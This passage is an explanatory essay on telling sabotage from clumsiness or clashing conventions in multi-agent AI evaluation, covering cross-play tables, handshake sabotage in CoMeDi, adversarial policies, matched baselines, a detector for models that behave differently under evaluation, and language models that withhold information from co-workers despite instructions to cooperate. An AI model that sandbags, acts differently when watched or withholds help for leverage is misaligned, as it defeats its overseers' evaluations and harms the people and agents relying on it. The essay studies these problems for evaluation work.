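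It also helps to know how well any co-player could do beside a given agent. Wang and colleagues trained a "best response" to each partner, an agent that learns only to score as well as possible with that partner. They call the gap between its score and another agent's "cooperative regret". In the orchard, the evaluator could train a best response to D. If even that agent gathered only 12 apples, D would be leaving any co-player little chance to do better. If it gathered 17, there would be a way to work with D that the other co-players hadn't found. For instance, D might leave the corridor whenever the co-player backs off three cells.

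### CoMeDi: clashes and sabotage with a known cause

In most real cross-play tables, nobody knows why a pair scored badly. The experiments with CoMeDi, a training method from Sarkar and colleagues, are an exception because the researchers chose what to reward and could strengthen or weaken the incentive to sabotage.

CoMeDi builds a set of conventions one team at a time. Each new team learns to maximise

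self-play return − α × cross-play return + β × mixed-play return

where α and β are weights, and the cross-play partner is the earlier team that the new one gets on with best. When β is zero, the new team earns reward only for scoring well by itself and badly with the earlier team. It can do this legitimately by finding a way of playing that doesn't fit with the old one. It can also use a handshake, like the misplaced plate described earlier, and sabotage strangers. A handshake takes as little as one step and costs the team almost nothing in self-play.

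Mixed-play removes most of the benefit of a handshake. For a random number of steps at the start of an episode, each player's moves come from a random mixture of the new team's policy and the earlier team's. The episode then switches to ordinary self-play without any signal, and only the self-play steps count towards the reward. An agent that sees a failed handshake can no longer conclude that its partner is a stranger, so if it sabotages the game, it may be hurting its own team.

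Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, a game with two players on a line of five positions. On each of two turns, the players simultaneously move one or two positions left or right. They gain a point if they land on the same position and lose a fifth of a point for each position between them. Stepping off the line ends the game and loses them one point for every turn remaining. Scores range from −2 to 2.

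| Weight on mixed-play (β) | With own partner | With the first team | Games with a step off the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% |

With a weight of 0.5, the new team and the first team each scored a perfect 2 by themselves, so neither lacked skill. The new team also never stepped off the line, yet the two teams scored only 0.200 together. Incompatibility alone accounts for this shortfall of 1.8 points, and removing mixed-play increased the shortfall by only another 0.6. An evaluator who took a very low cross-play score as a sign of sabotage would have been wrong about the new team.

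The gap is larger than would usually arise by chance, because the researchers were still rewarding the new team for being incompatible. But nobody selected the OvercookedV2 pairs for incompatibility, and some averaged below zero.

Counting the steps off the line also understates the sabotage. Even if every game with such a step had ended with the worst possible score of −2, the other 84% would have averaged about −0.09, still below 0.200. At a weight of 0.25, the new team never stepped off the line, but it made poor moves to keep its cross-play score low, and as a result played imperfectly with its own partner. An evaluator who looks only for blatant acts would miss these poor moves.

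The researchers also wrote two simple bots to stand in for people with different habits. When two moves are equally good, one bot goes left and the other goes right. The first team scored 0.384 with the left-going bot and 1.368 with the right-going bot. The new team, with a weight of 0.5, scored 1.384 and 0.128. Splitting these four scores in the same way as the orchard table gives agent and co-player effects of less than 0.07 and pairing effects of 0.56. This is close to a pure clash of conventions, in which every player is competent and the score depends on the pairing.

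### Would the behaviour suit any partner?

Mixed-play doesn't prevent every handshake. Sarkar and colleagues note that if signalling carries no penalty, an agent can repeat its handshake at every step to keep checking who its partner is. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports sabotage even with mixed-play and proposes a stricter training rule, under which the agent's policy must be the best reply to at least one possible partner. In its example game, one player has an action that gives both players −1 whatever the other does. An agent that learns only to lower its partner's score will always choose this action. The rule prevents this because the action isn't the best reply to any partner, so the agent picks one that would have worked with a different partner.

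Evaluators can apply the same idea to recorded behaviour by checking whether an agent's harmful actions would make sense with any partner. If they would, as going left on the beam would with a partner that also goes left, a clash of conventions is a reasonable explanation. If they would make sense with no partner, as with stepping off the line, the remaining explanations are incompetence and sabotage.

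Wang and colleagues argue that this rule still misses some sabotage. An agent may be an ideal partner for its own teammate and do harm only in situations that this teammate never causes. They therefore suggest estimating how well the best possible partner could do from each situation the agent gets into with strangers. In the orchard, the evaluator would start episodes when D enters the corridor and train a co-player only on those episodes. If no co-player could recover, D's move would have ruined the game for any partner.

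But even that would not establish what D's behaviour is meant to produce. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its designers may have rewarded it for safety or for making strangers fail. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage by the training objective rather than the behaviour. Evaluators should read the training objective when they can, but for many agents it isn't available.

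They also test for handshakes by pairing each of their agents with its best response and replacing a growing share of the best response's moves with random ones. An agent that relied on a handshake would turn on its partner once the signal failed, so the score should drop suddenly. In Counter Circuit it fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random moves to 102.3 with half of them random and 16.3 with all of them random, which counts against a handshake. A sudden drop would have been harder to interpret, because a brittle agent might also fail as soon as its partner did something unusual.

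### When people feel blocked

Sarkar and colleagues also asked 25 people to play Overcooked with four bots, for two 40-second rounds each in two kitchens. In Coordination Ring, where the chefs easily get in each other's way, participants averaged 2.08 with a bot trained by ordinary self-play and 3.68 with the CoMeDi bot. A smaller group playing with an expert human averaged 3.25.

Players often complained that the self-play bot would "block" them. One described it standing in the way with an onion in its hand while the player tried to fetch a plate. Another said it cooperated at first, then got in the way of the stoves and ended up in a corner doing nothing. The bot had learned only to raise its team's score, and it most likely behaved this way because people had put it in situations it had never practised. However, these reports would also fit Agent D well.

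A third bot had learned from eight teams trained to minimise cross-play without any mixed-play, the method that produced sabotage on the beam. It scored 2.48 with people, no worse than the self-play bot. An evaluator could not have worked out from the score and the complaints which bot's training had rewarded making strangers fail.

People's accounts can still help locate a problem. One player, blocked by another of the bots in the smaller kitchen, wrote, "I think he was trying to place the onion". The evaluator could test this guess by putting the bot in the same position with a free space for the onion and seeing whether it moved on.

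### Hiding the agent from the co-player

A co-player can lose because another agent physically stops it or because what it sees confuses it. Opening the corridor in the orchard removed the physical obstruction, but what the co-player saw could still confuse it. Evaluators can also do the reverse by hiding the agent from the co-player while leaving its body in place.

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test in simulated contests between humanoid robots. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the policy of a runner trained by self-play and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as much practice as the runner had received. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

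To find out how, they replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed one typical of the start of a game. They did not change the blocker's policy.

| Blocker's share of wins | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker trained to beat this runner | 86% | 1% |

Hiding an ordinary blocker from the runner made the runner do worse, because it could no longer see what to avoid, but hiding the trained blocker made the runner almost unbeatable. The trained blocker had therefore been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, and it was barely a physical obstacle.

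The evaluator needs the row for the ordinary blocker to know how much the hiding itself lowers the co-player's score. In the orchard, the evaluator would show the co-player a fixed picture with D outside the corridor, then do the same with E. If the co-player still earned about 11 apples beside D and lost few beside E, D's body would be the cause of the low score. If its score beside D rose towards 17, the co-player had been giving up at the sight of D. The first result is more likely, since the co-player did well in the earlier rerun, where it could see D but also walk through it.

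### Brittleness as a target

A co-player's brittleness does not clear the agent beside it. The runner, for example, was brittle, since a robust runner would have stepped past an opponent lying on the floor, but the blocker had also learned to win by exploiting that weakness.

Gleave and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar opponent would have done as well by testing one that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in the running contest and in sumo wrestling, so the runner could cope with unfamiliar opponents in general. In a penalty shootout, however, these opponents won between 30% and 50% of games against some victims, so an evaluator would have had more reason to blame the victim for its losses there.

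Retraining the runner against the blocker protected it from that blocker. The researchers then repeated the attack with the same training objective and found a new blocker that beat the retrained runner by physically getting in its way rather than by affecting what it saw. Later researchers produced stronger attacks. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) extended them to games where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, and found that retraining against its attackers also made victims substantially more resilient to attackers produced by other methods. In 2025, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* used its best-reply rule to look for such weaknesses in cooperative games.

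In a cross-play table, an adversary of this kind can look like an agent whose conventions clash with its partner's. Both produce a pairing effect, because the adversary does great damage to the co-player it trained against and perhaps little to others. C has the same pattern. It could be stopping at the corridor entrance out of clumsiness, or because it learned in training that stopping there harms this particular co-player.

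The training history can help decide between these. Gleave's blockers each trained for 20 million steps against a frozen victim. If C never encountered the brittle co-player before the test and can't learn during an episode, it could not have tuned its behaviour to that co-player, although it might have trained with similar ones. Evaluators should therefore withhold their co-players from developers, as Melting Pot does with its background populations.

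The evaluator can also put undirected agents in C's place, as Gleave and colleagues did. The brittle co-player still gets 3 fewer apples with C than with the random baseline. This comparison makes C look more suspicious than it should, because a random walker reaches the corridor only occasionally, whereas C has to pass through it on every trip to collect apples.

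## Comparing the agent with harmless agents of equal skill

To judge whether C's conduct is suspicious, an evaluator should compare C with equally clumsy agents that are only trying to pick apples, rather than with the random walker or the skilled Agent E. If the co-player does as badly beside those clumsy agents as it does beside C, clumsiness is enough to explain the loss.

Such a group is a competence-matched baseline. Its members are about as skilled as the agent under test, and their training gave them no reason to harm anyone. The loss that remains after this comparison is the excess loss:

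excess loss = (co-player's average return beside the matched agents) − (co-player's average return beside the agent under test)

Suppose that when playing with the brittle co-player, C gathers 6 apples per episode for itself and D gathers 10. Harmless agents that gather 6 leave the co-player 11.5 apples, and harmless agents that gather 10 leave it 15. The co-player gets 11 with either C or D, so C's excess loss is 0.5 apples and D's is 4. With E as the baseline, the loss was 6 in both cases. We should expect nearly all of C's damage from an agent that gathers so few apples, but D's score explains only about a third of its damage.

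### Running the comparison

The evaluator first measures how well the agent under test does its own job. In the orchard this is the number of apples it gathers, but many tests cover several games with different scoring. The Melting Pot contest that Tešić and colleagues analysed put its games on one scale, on which the worst baseline agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. The evaluator then assembles several harmless agents with similar scores and runs each with the same co-players, map and random seeds as the agent under test.

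A single average score can hide large differences in skill, so it may be worth matching agents on several abilities, such as speed and route-finding. But matching on the conduct in question would defeat the comparison. If the matched agents also had to spend as long in the corridor as D does, the co-player would lose about as much with them as with D, and the comparison would show no excess loss whatever D's aim.

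The interval around the excess loss has to allow for luck within episodes and for the choice of matched agents. Shared seeds help less here because two different agents soon make the same episode unfold differently, so we assume a correlation of 0.5. With the earlier standard deviation of 5 apples and 100 episodes in each condition, luck then contributes a standard error of 0.5 apples. If there are ten matched agents, and the co-player's true average varies between them with a standard deviation of 1.5 apples, the choice of agents contributes a standard error of 0.47. Together these give a 95% interval that extends about 1.4 apples either side of the estimate. The interval is −0.9 to 1.9 apples for C's excess loss and 2.6 to 5.4 for D's.

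With only one matched agent, D's interval would run from 0.9 to 7.1. The evaluator wouldn't know that range, because measuring how much harmless agents vary requires more than one agent.

### Where matched agents come from

The quickest way to make a weak agent is to take a skilled, harmless one and replace some of its moves with random ones, raising the share until its score matches C's. But random moves do not reproduce systematic mistakes. Suppose C often stops at the corridor entrance for ten steps. If one move in five is random and standing still is one of five possible actions, a noisy expert that would otherwise keep walking stands still on 4% of its steps. The chance of ten such steps in a row is about one in a hundred trillion. A baseline of noisy experts would therefore block the corridor too little and make C look hostile. Holding each random move for several steps would help a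 little, but random moves would still spread the mistakes evenly, while C makes them in particular places.

Checkpoints, which are copies of an agent saved during training, make more realistic beginners. An early checkpoint may turn around in corridors or get stuck at walls because it hasn't yet learned to navigate. The evaluator should take checkpoints from a separate training run with a harmless reward, because earlier copies of D may already obstruct other agents, and comparing D with them would hide part of the harm.

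An agent that trained alone in the orchard cannot have learned to obstruct others or to give way to them. Matched agents trained this way are useful when the innocent explanation for D's behavior is that D never learned to give way either, because any loss D causes beyond theirs must come from something else. But if D trained among other agents and had every chance to learn to give way, agents trained alone set too lenient a standard.

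An older experiment shows why training the matched agents alongside other agents, and rewarding each one only for the apples it collects, may not keep them harmless.

### How network size changes aggression

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained small neural networks to play Gathering, a game in which two players collect apples worth 1 point each. Either player can fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but the agents still learned to fire often when apples were scarce, because a player whose rival is out of the game can collect all the apples. When apples were very abundant, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack. An evaluator who wants harmless agents that have experience playing alongside others could therefore train them with more apples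 than the players can collect.

In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. Either can catch it alone, but the reward is higher if both are near when it is caught. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes in each game. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

Their explanation is that extra capacity helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes careful aim, while picking apples peacefully hardly depends on what the rival does. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because the wolves have to coordinate. Other settings had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were less cooperative, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were more cooperative.

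Smaller networks are therefore a risky source of matched agents. A small network may be harmless only because it can't learn the harmful behaviour, and the evaluator would then attribute a difference in capacity to D's aims. Leibo and colleagues mention that in corridors, both standing aside for a partner and blocking a rival may take coordination. A small network might be unable to learn to step in just as the co-player approaches, as D does, even if its training rewarded it. One check is to train harmless networks of several sizes, stop each at the same score, and see whether the co-player's return still depends on size.

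These networks were tiny by present standards, with two layers of 32 units by default, but evaluators of language models have a similar problem. Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two studies from 2025. In one, models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less, and in the other, reasoning models became free-riders in repeated games about a shared fund. If an evaluator uses an older, weaker model as the harmless match for a new one, some of the excess loss may reflect this general trend. In the Foundation's own experiments, recent models also consistently chose the selfish action in one-round dilemmas, with reasoning switched on or off, so evaluators can't assume that a current off-the-shelf model is a harmless baseline.

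### Skill alone and skill in company

D's score of 10 understates its skill, because D isn't picking apples while it stands in the corridor blocking the co-player. Harmless agents that gather 10 apples beside the co-player are therefore weaker pickers than D. The evaluator can avoid this mismatch by testing each agent alone in the orchard and matching on those scores instead.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
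|---|---|---|
| Co-player's apples beside the agent | 11 | 11 |
| Beside agents matched on paired score | 11.5 | 15 |
| Excess loss | 0.5 | 4 |
| Beside agents matched on solo score | 11.4 | 13.5 |
| Excess loss | 0.4 | 2.5 |

C's result barely changes, since C is about as clumsy alone as in company. D's excess loss falls from 4 to 2.5 because the new matched agents are better pickers and leave fewer apples for the co-player. (E leaves it 17 despite being skilled, but we can suppose that E learned to share the orchard, while the matched agents gather only for themselves.)

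Comparing the agent with a more skilled harmless agent won't always reduce the excess loss. A little more skill helps the co-player when the harmless agents are very weak, mostly because there are fewer collisions, but hurts it when they are already good, mostly because they leave fewer apples. The evaluator should plot the co-player's return against the skill of many harmless agents before guessing which way a bad match would shift the result.

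Solo scores can also mislead in the other direction, because skill can drop sharply among strangers, as it did for the Overcooked pairs. If D is less able to pick apples when a stranger is around, agents matched to its solo score are too skilled. One compromise is to measure D's skill beside a moving obstacle that eats no apples, which disturbs D somewhat as a stranger would but doesn't compete with it. But an agent that blocks anything that moves would still score low. Without a cleaner measure, it seems best to report both figures and say that D's excess loss is roughly 2.5 to 4 apples.

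An evaluator who reports only the total excess loss can also miss most of the difference between an agent and equally skilled harmless agents. Alongside D, the co-player lost 8 apples through blocking and 1 through the apples D took. Suppose that alongside harmless agents matched to D on solo score, it lost 1 apple through blocking and 5.5 through apples taken. D's excess loss is then 7 apples for blocking and −4.5 for apples taken, which add up to 2.5. D blocks far more than the harmless agents do and competes for apples far less.

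### Estimating capability and propensity together

D's paired score mixes what it can do with what it tends to do. Some recent statistical models try to estimate the two separately. They build on item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of passing a test item depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability, b is the difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

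In this formula more ability always helps. Propensities don't work that way, since an agent can be too cautious as well as too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* therefore gives each item an "ideal band" with a lower limit and an upper limit:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity. A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and the curve is steeper for narrow bands. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

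The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average. A reckless agent takes the third and an overcautious one the first. The band for this item runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a basic steepness of 1, the formula gives a success probability of 1 for an agent at −1, about 0.54 for an agent at 1, and about 0.04 for an agent at 3.

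To test the model, the researchers wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency and not a lack of ability. They used seven graded instructions to push twelve language models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the estimated propensity correlated with the instruction at 0.9 or more, but one model hardly responded to instructions about introversion, where the correlation was 0.12.

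They also tested whether propensities help predict success on six existing benchmarks. One predictor used ratings of the abilities each question requires, and another also used ratings of the propensities. On benchmarks not used in training, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068). AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. On benchmarks used in training, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. The improvement on new benchmarks is small, and all six benchmarks involved answering questions rather than sharing an environment with other agents.

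Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, including altruism, cooperativeness and competitiveness. They treat cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate because an agent in a team game may be high on both. A language model wrote the battery's 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and a second model assigned its own bands without seeing the intended ones. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of questions, and both ends of the bands were within one level of each other on 83.2%. The battery is still at an early stage, and Romero and colleagues have not yet used the questions to estimate any system's propensities.

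In the orchard, suitable items might be moments when D and the co-player reach the corridor together. An agent gets stuck if it never gives way and gathers little if it always does, so workable rates of giving way lie in between. The evaluator could estimate D's tendency to give way from many such moments, provided they were easy enough that D's skill at moving didn't matter.

### The competent and careful driver

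Comparing an agent with harmless agents of equal skill is the right way to judge hostility, but it leaves out the harm an agent does through clumsiness. Ignoring that harm would be unacceptable on public roads, so regulators compare automated vehicles with a fixed level of skill. One example is UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping systems that steer and brake a car within its lane. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

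The regulation from UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, classes a crash as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it, and requires the automated system to avoid preventable crashes. It gives two models of this driver. In the first, the driver notices another car cutting in once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g within 0.6 seconds, but brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second, the driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it.

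Anyone can run and check a reference written down in this much detail. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked the models against 38 real near-crashes from the United States in which another car had cut in. They removed the human driver's braking from each recording and let the models respond instead. The first model usually braked later than the human had, by a median of half a second in the 34 cases where it reacted. It crashed three times, although none of the human drivers had. The second model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

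If the reference driver is too slow, an automated car can cause crashes that a careful person would have avoided and still pass. If the reference reacts to every small drift, the car may fail for crashes that no person could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues recommend validating reference driver models on near-crashes and crashes, because everyday driving is a poor guide to behavior in emergencies. Matched agents also need to be validated in the situations where harm occurs, because an agent that resembles C in open ground may behave quite differently at the corridor, where most of the damage happens.

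The standard has since spread to fully driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules that require them to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that these vehicles can't rely on systems that change themselves by learning in real time. This restriction matters for testing because a comparison with a reference holds only for the agent as it was when tested.

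An orchard rule of this kind might be that a competent and careful picker leaves the corridor within two steps when a co-player comes near. Both C and D would break it, which would give an evaluator good reason to keep either agent out of the orchard, but no reason to think that C was hostile.

### Reference agents known to be hostile

C's excess loss of about half an apple could mean that C is harmless or that the test cannot detect hostility in an agent so weak. To tell which, the evaluator needs agents built to be hostile, such as agents rewarded in training for lowering the co-player's return. These should cover the same range of skill as the harmless agents and go through the same procedure.

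Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used this approach to test a detector for language models that behave differently during evaluation. The detector looks for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The researchers set its threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models, then told models to be extremely cautious either only on items in one category or only after a trigger phrase. The detector flagged at least 80% of these runs. It can miss a model that is equally cautious on every item, and catching such a model may require an earlier estimate of its ability.

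The same kind of check could help with matching. An agent that feigns clumsiness is matched with less skilled harmless agents, which lowers its measured excess loss. If it misses easy apples but reaches difficult ones, its skill score may be understating its ability.

An evaluator can set a threshold for excess loss in a similar way, by testing each harmless agent as if it were the suspect. With the spread assumed earlier, about one harmless agent in ten would show an excess loss above 2.1 apples. D exceeds this with either match, but the strength of the evidence against it depends heavily on which measure of skill is right. About one harmless agent in fifteen would reach D's excess loss of 2.5 apples under one measure, while fewer than one in a hundred would reach its excess loss of 4 under the other. The 95% intervals don't show how often harmless agents would reach these losses, because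 they concern D's difference from the average harmless agent, and individual harmless agents vary around that average.

Suppose the test flags nine out of ten hostile agents with D's skill, but only three out of ten with C's. A harmless agent passes 90% of the time and a hostile agent with C's skill passes 70% of the time. C's pass is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if C is harmless as if it is hostile, so it is very weak evidence that C is harmless.

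Making a language model reliably hostile is difficult. In one experiment, ten language-model agents voted on how to invest shared resources over 30 rounds. The researchers told some of them to deplete the resources while appearing reasonable, and varied the proportion of these saboteurs from none to 90%. The saboteurs drifted back towards cooperation, and the voting systems broke down only when saboteurs made up a very large share of the group. An evaluator who didn't notice that the saboteurs had partly stopped attacking could easily have concluded that the voting systems were robust.

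Repeating the instruction every round or training the model for the role may reduce this drift. Either way, the evaluator should check what the hostile agents chose in each round. Keeping only the hostile agents whose co-players lost heavily would make the test's detection rate look much better than it is, because the test is bound to catch those agents.

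## Automating part of the task to separate skill from willingness

Finding harmless agents that match C and D takes work, and the result depends on how the evaluator measures skill. Sometimes it is easier to have software do the difficult part of the task perfectly and leave the agent only the choices that affect others. If the co-player still loses, the agent's lack of skill at the automated part can't be the reason. In the reverse test, software makes the considerate choices and the agent does the skilled work.

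Walking is the part of the orchard task that takes skill. Suppose C and D only choose where to go, and software walks them there without bumping into anything. The co-player then gets 14 apples beside C, up from 11, but still gets 11 beside D, which keeps choosing the corridor. In the reverse test, the agents walk for themselves, but software sends them out of the corridor whenever the co-player comes near. The co-player gets 12 apples beside C, which moves clumsily on its way out, and 14 beside D. Neither test brings the co-player up to the 17 apples it gets beside E, because an agent that moves well and also keeps out of the corridor has more time to pick apples.

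Willingness here means only that the agent makes the helpful choice when it easily can. An agent that never learned to give way would count as unwilling, even if it wasn't trying to obstruct anyone.

The method is hard to apply to small game-playing networks. A network that outputs one step at a time can't output a destination, so the evaluator would have to retrain it or guess where it was heading, and either could change the behaviour under test. The method suits language models better because they already take instructions in words and act through software.

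### A company where sharing is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) applied this idea to language models. Ten copies of one model work for an invented company for 20 rounds. Each agent starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and a public directory lists who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces. In its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but every agent is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

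The best policy is for an agent to request every piece it lacks, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it can. An agent can request pieces in one round and submit the task in the next, so 20 rounds allow ten cycles, and ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

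In the Auto-Request condition, software requests every missing piece from the agent that holds it, and the models decide whether to send it. In Auto-Fulfill, software answers every request truthfully, and the models decide what to request and when to submit. The table gives the number of finished tasks as a share of the ceiling, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Baseline | Auto-Request | Auto-Fulfill |
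|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

All eight models date from 2025 and newer ones have superseded them, so the figures are mainly useful for judging the method.

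Automating part of the task showed that o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash failed for different reasons, although their baseline results were similar. Gemini-2.5-Flash did well once software made the requests, so it was sending what others needed but failing to ask for what it needed. o3 did well only when software did the sending. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every condition, so it seems to have had trouble with both requesting and sending information. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information.

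### What the models still had to do

Auto-Request isolates willingness only if the models have nothing left to do except send information. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to agents that withhold, delay or alter information, but their appendix suggests that the models also still had to submit their own tasks. With automated requests, o3-mini submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had every piece, down from 95.4% at baseline. If submission had been automatic, the figure would have been 100%. An agent loses its own revenue when it leaves such a task unsubmitted, so unwillingness to help others is a poor explanation for the missing submissions.

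It is hard to calculate how much of the shortfall this accounts for, because the submission rate can't simply be the share of ready tasks that were submitted. If it were, o3's baseline results of about 34 finished tasks and a 44.6% submission rate would mean that more than 40 ready tasks went unsubmitted. But ten agents can hold only 20 tasks at a time, and they get a new one only after submitting an old one.

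The drop in o3-mini's output is also odd. An agent that refuses to share should do no worse when software takes over its requesting, yet o3-mini fell from 50.4% of the ceiling to 17.2%. It had answered 94.6% of requests at baseline, which hardly suggests reluctance. (The appendix's comparison of episode lengths gives 70.5% for what seem to be the same runs, so this figure is less secure than it looks.)

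The number of requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini. If the 100 pieces are split evenly, each agent starts with ten and lacks about seven of the eight it needs, so each agent receives requests for about seven pieces in the first round. The software asks again every round for whatever is still missing, and as pieces spread, it has more agents to ask. o3-mini's response rate fell to 76.5%, and messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3.

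Well-intentioned agents can still fail when they are overloaded. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) studies why honest, competent agents fail when they schedule meetings for professors and students. A single agent with all the information could solve each scenario, but simple strategies often fail when several requests arrive at once and few time slots are free.

Still, seven requests isn't many, and both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 handled that many. o3-mini may be unusually easy to overload, or it may share mainly when it's offered something in return. Another model's request can include such an offer, but an automated request probably doesn't.

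GPT-5-mini's results are also hard to explain by withholding alone. Under Auto-Request, its response rate rose from 45.4% to 65.0%, while its output halved. Response rate is also an imperfect measure of goodwill, because when three agents hold the same piece and receive the same request, only one needs to answer. In runs with 20 agents, even the perfect program answered only 85% of requests.

Auto-Fulfill removes the need for goodwill, but it also removes the work of answering requests. o3's score of 94.9% shows that it can request and submit when it has nothing else to do, but it might still struggle to request, submit and answer requests at once.

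An evaluator could fix much of this by automating submission too and by limiting automated requests to the number the model received at baseline. Putting one copy of the model among nine copies of the perfect program would also help, because when all ten agents are the same model, the group's output doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

### Private thoughts and remedies

The evidence for unwillingness is strongest for o3. The models write private thoughts each round, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these from 45 runs. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it contained phrases about withholding information, keeping leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases that could be innocent, such as "wait for replies". Of o3's thoughts, 39.3% counted as hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 0.1% for o3-mini, and none for Gemini-2.5-Pro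 or Claude Sonnet 4. o3 also used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" 27 times per 1,000 words, although the game has no market.

The result for o3-mini is further evidence against calling it unwilling. However, the thoughts and the scores may come from different runs, since the analysis of thoughts lists 27.2 finished tasks per run for o3-mini and the main results list 102.8. A later section discusses how far evaluators can trust such text.

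Some of o3's thoughts may also reflect a misunderstanding. One reads, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." The sender actually keeps a copy of anything it sends, but the published instructions use the word "transfer" and don't mention the copy. An agent that expects to lose a piece has a reason to hold on to it, even if it wants the whole group to do well. o3 could have noticed that pieces stayed on its list after it sent them. An evaluator could check whether it misunderstood by adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that senders keep a copy, and running the test again.

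Yadav and colleagues also tried three remedies. One spelled out the best policy in three steps. Another paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it sent. The third hid the other agents' revenues and public system messages, and removed the agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts. The table gives the change in finished tasks for five of the models.

| Model | Explicit steps | Payment for sharing | Limited visibility |
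|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |

o3 responded as an unwilling agent should, since payment almost tripled its output, from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5-mini did not. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling on the strength of the automation tests, but it gained more from explicit steps than from payment, and their discussion of the remedies puts it among the models that lack competence.

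The remedies can't cleanly separate the two causes. The explicit steps include an instruction to send what others request, so they could help a reluctant model as well as a confused one. Payment draws attention to sending, so it could help a model that had merely neglected it. GPT-4.1-mini's large relative gain from limited visibility is also small in absolute terms, from 12 tasks to 25 out of a possible 204.

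### Not helping and doing harm

Yadav and colleagues describe withholding as "sabotaging" other agents, which seems too strong. An agent that doesn't send a piece leaves its co-player where it was. Whether this counts as harm depends on the default, as it did when Alice kept her golf clubs. Here all agents are instructed to cooperate, so a co-player can reasonably expect the piece, and not getting it counts as a loss. But causing that loss need not be the aim of the behaviour. o3's thoughts are mostly about getting something in return for what it holds, and making the co-player wait is at most a means of getting a better deal.

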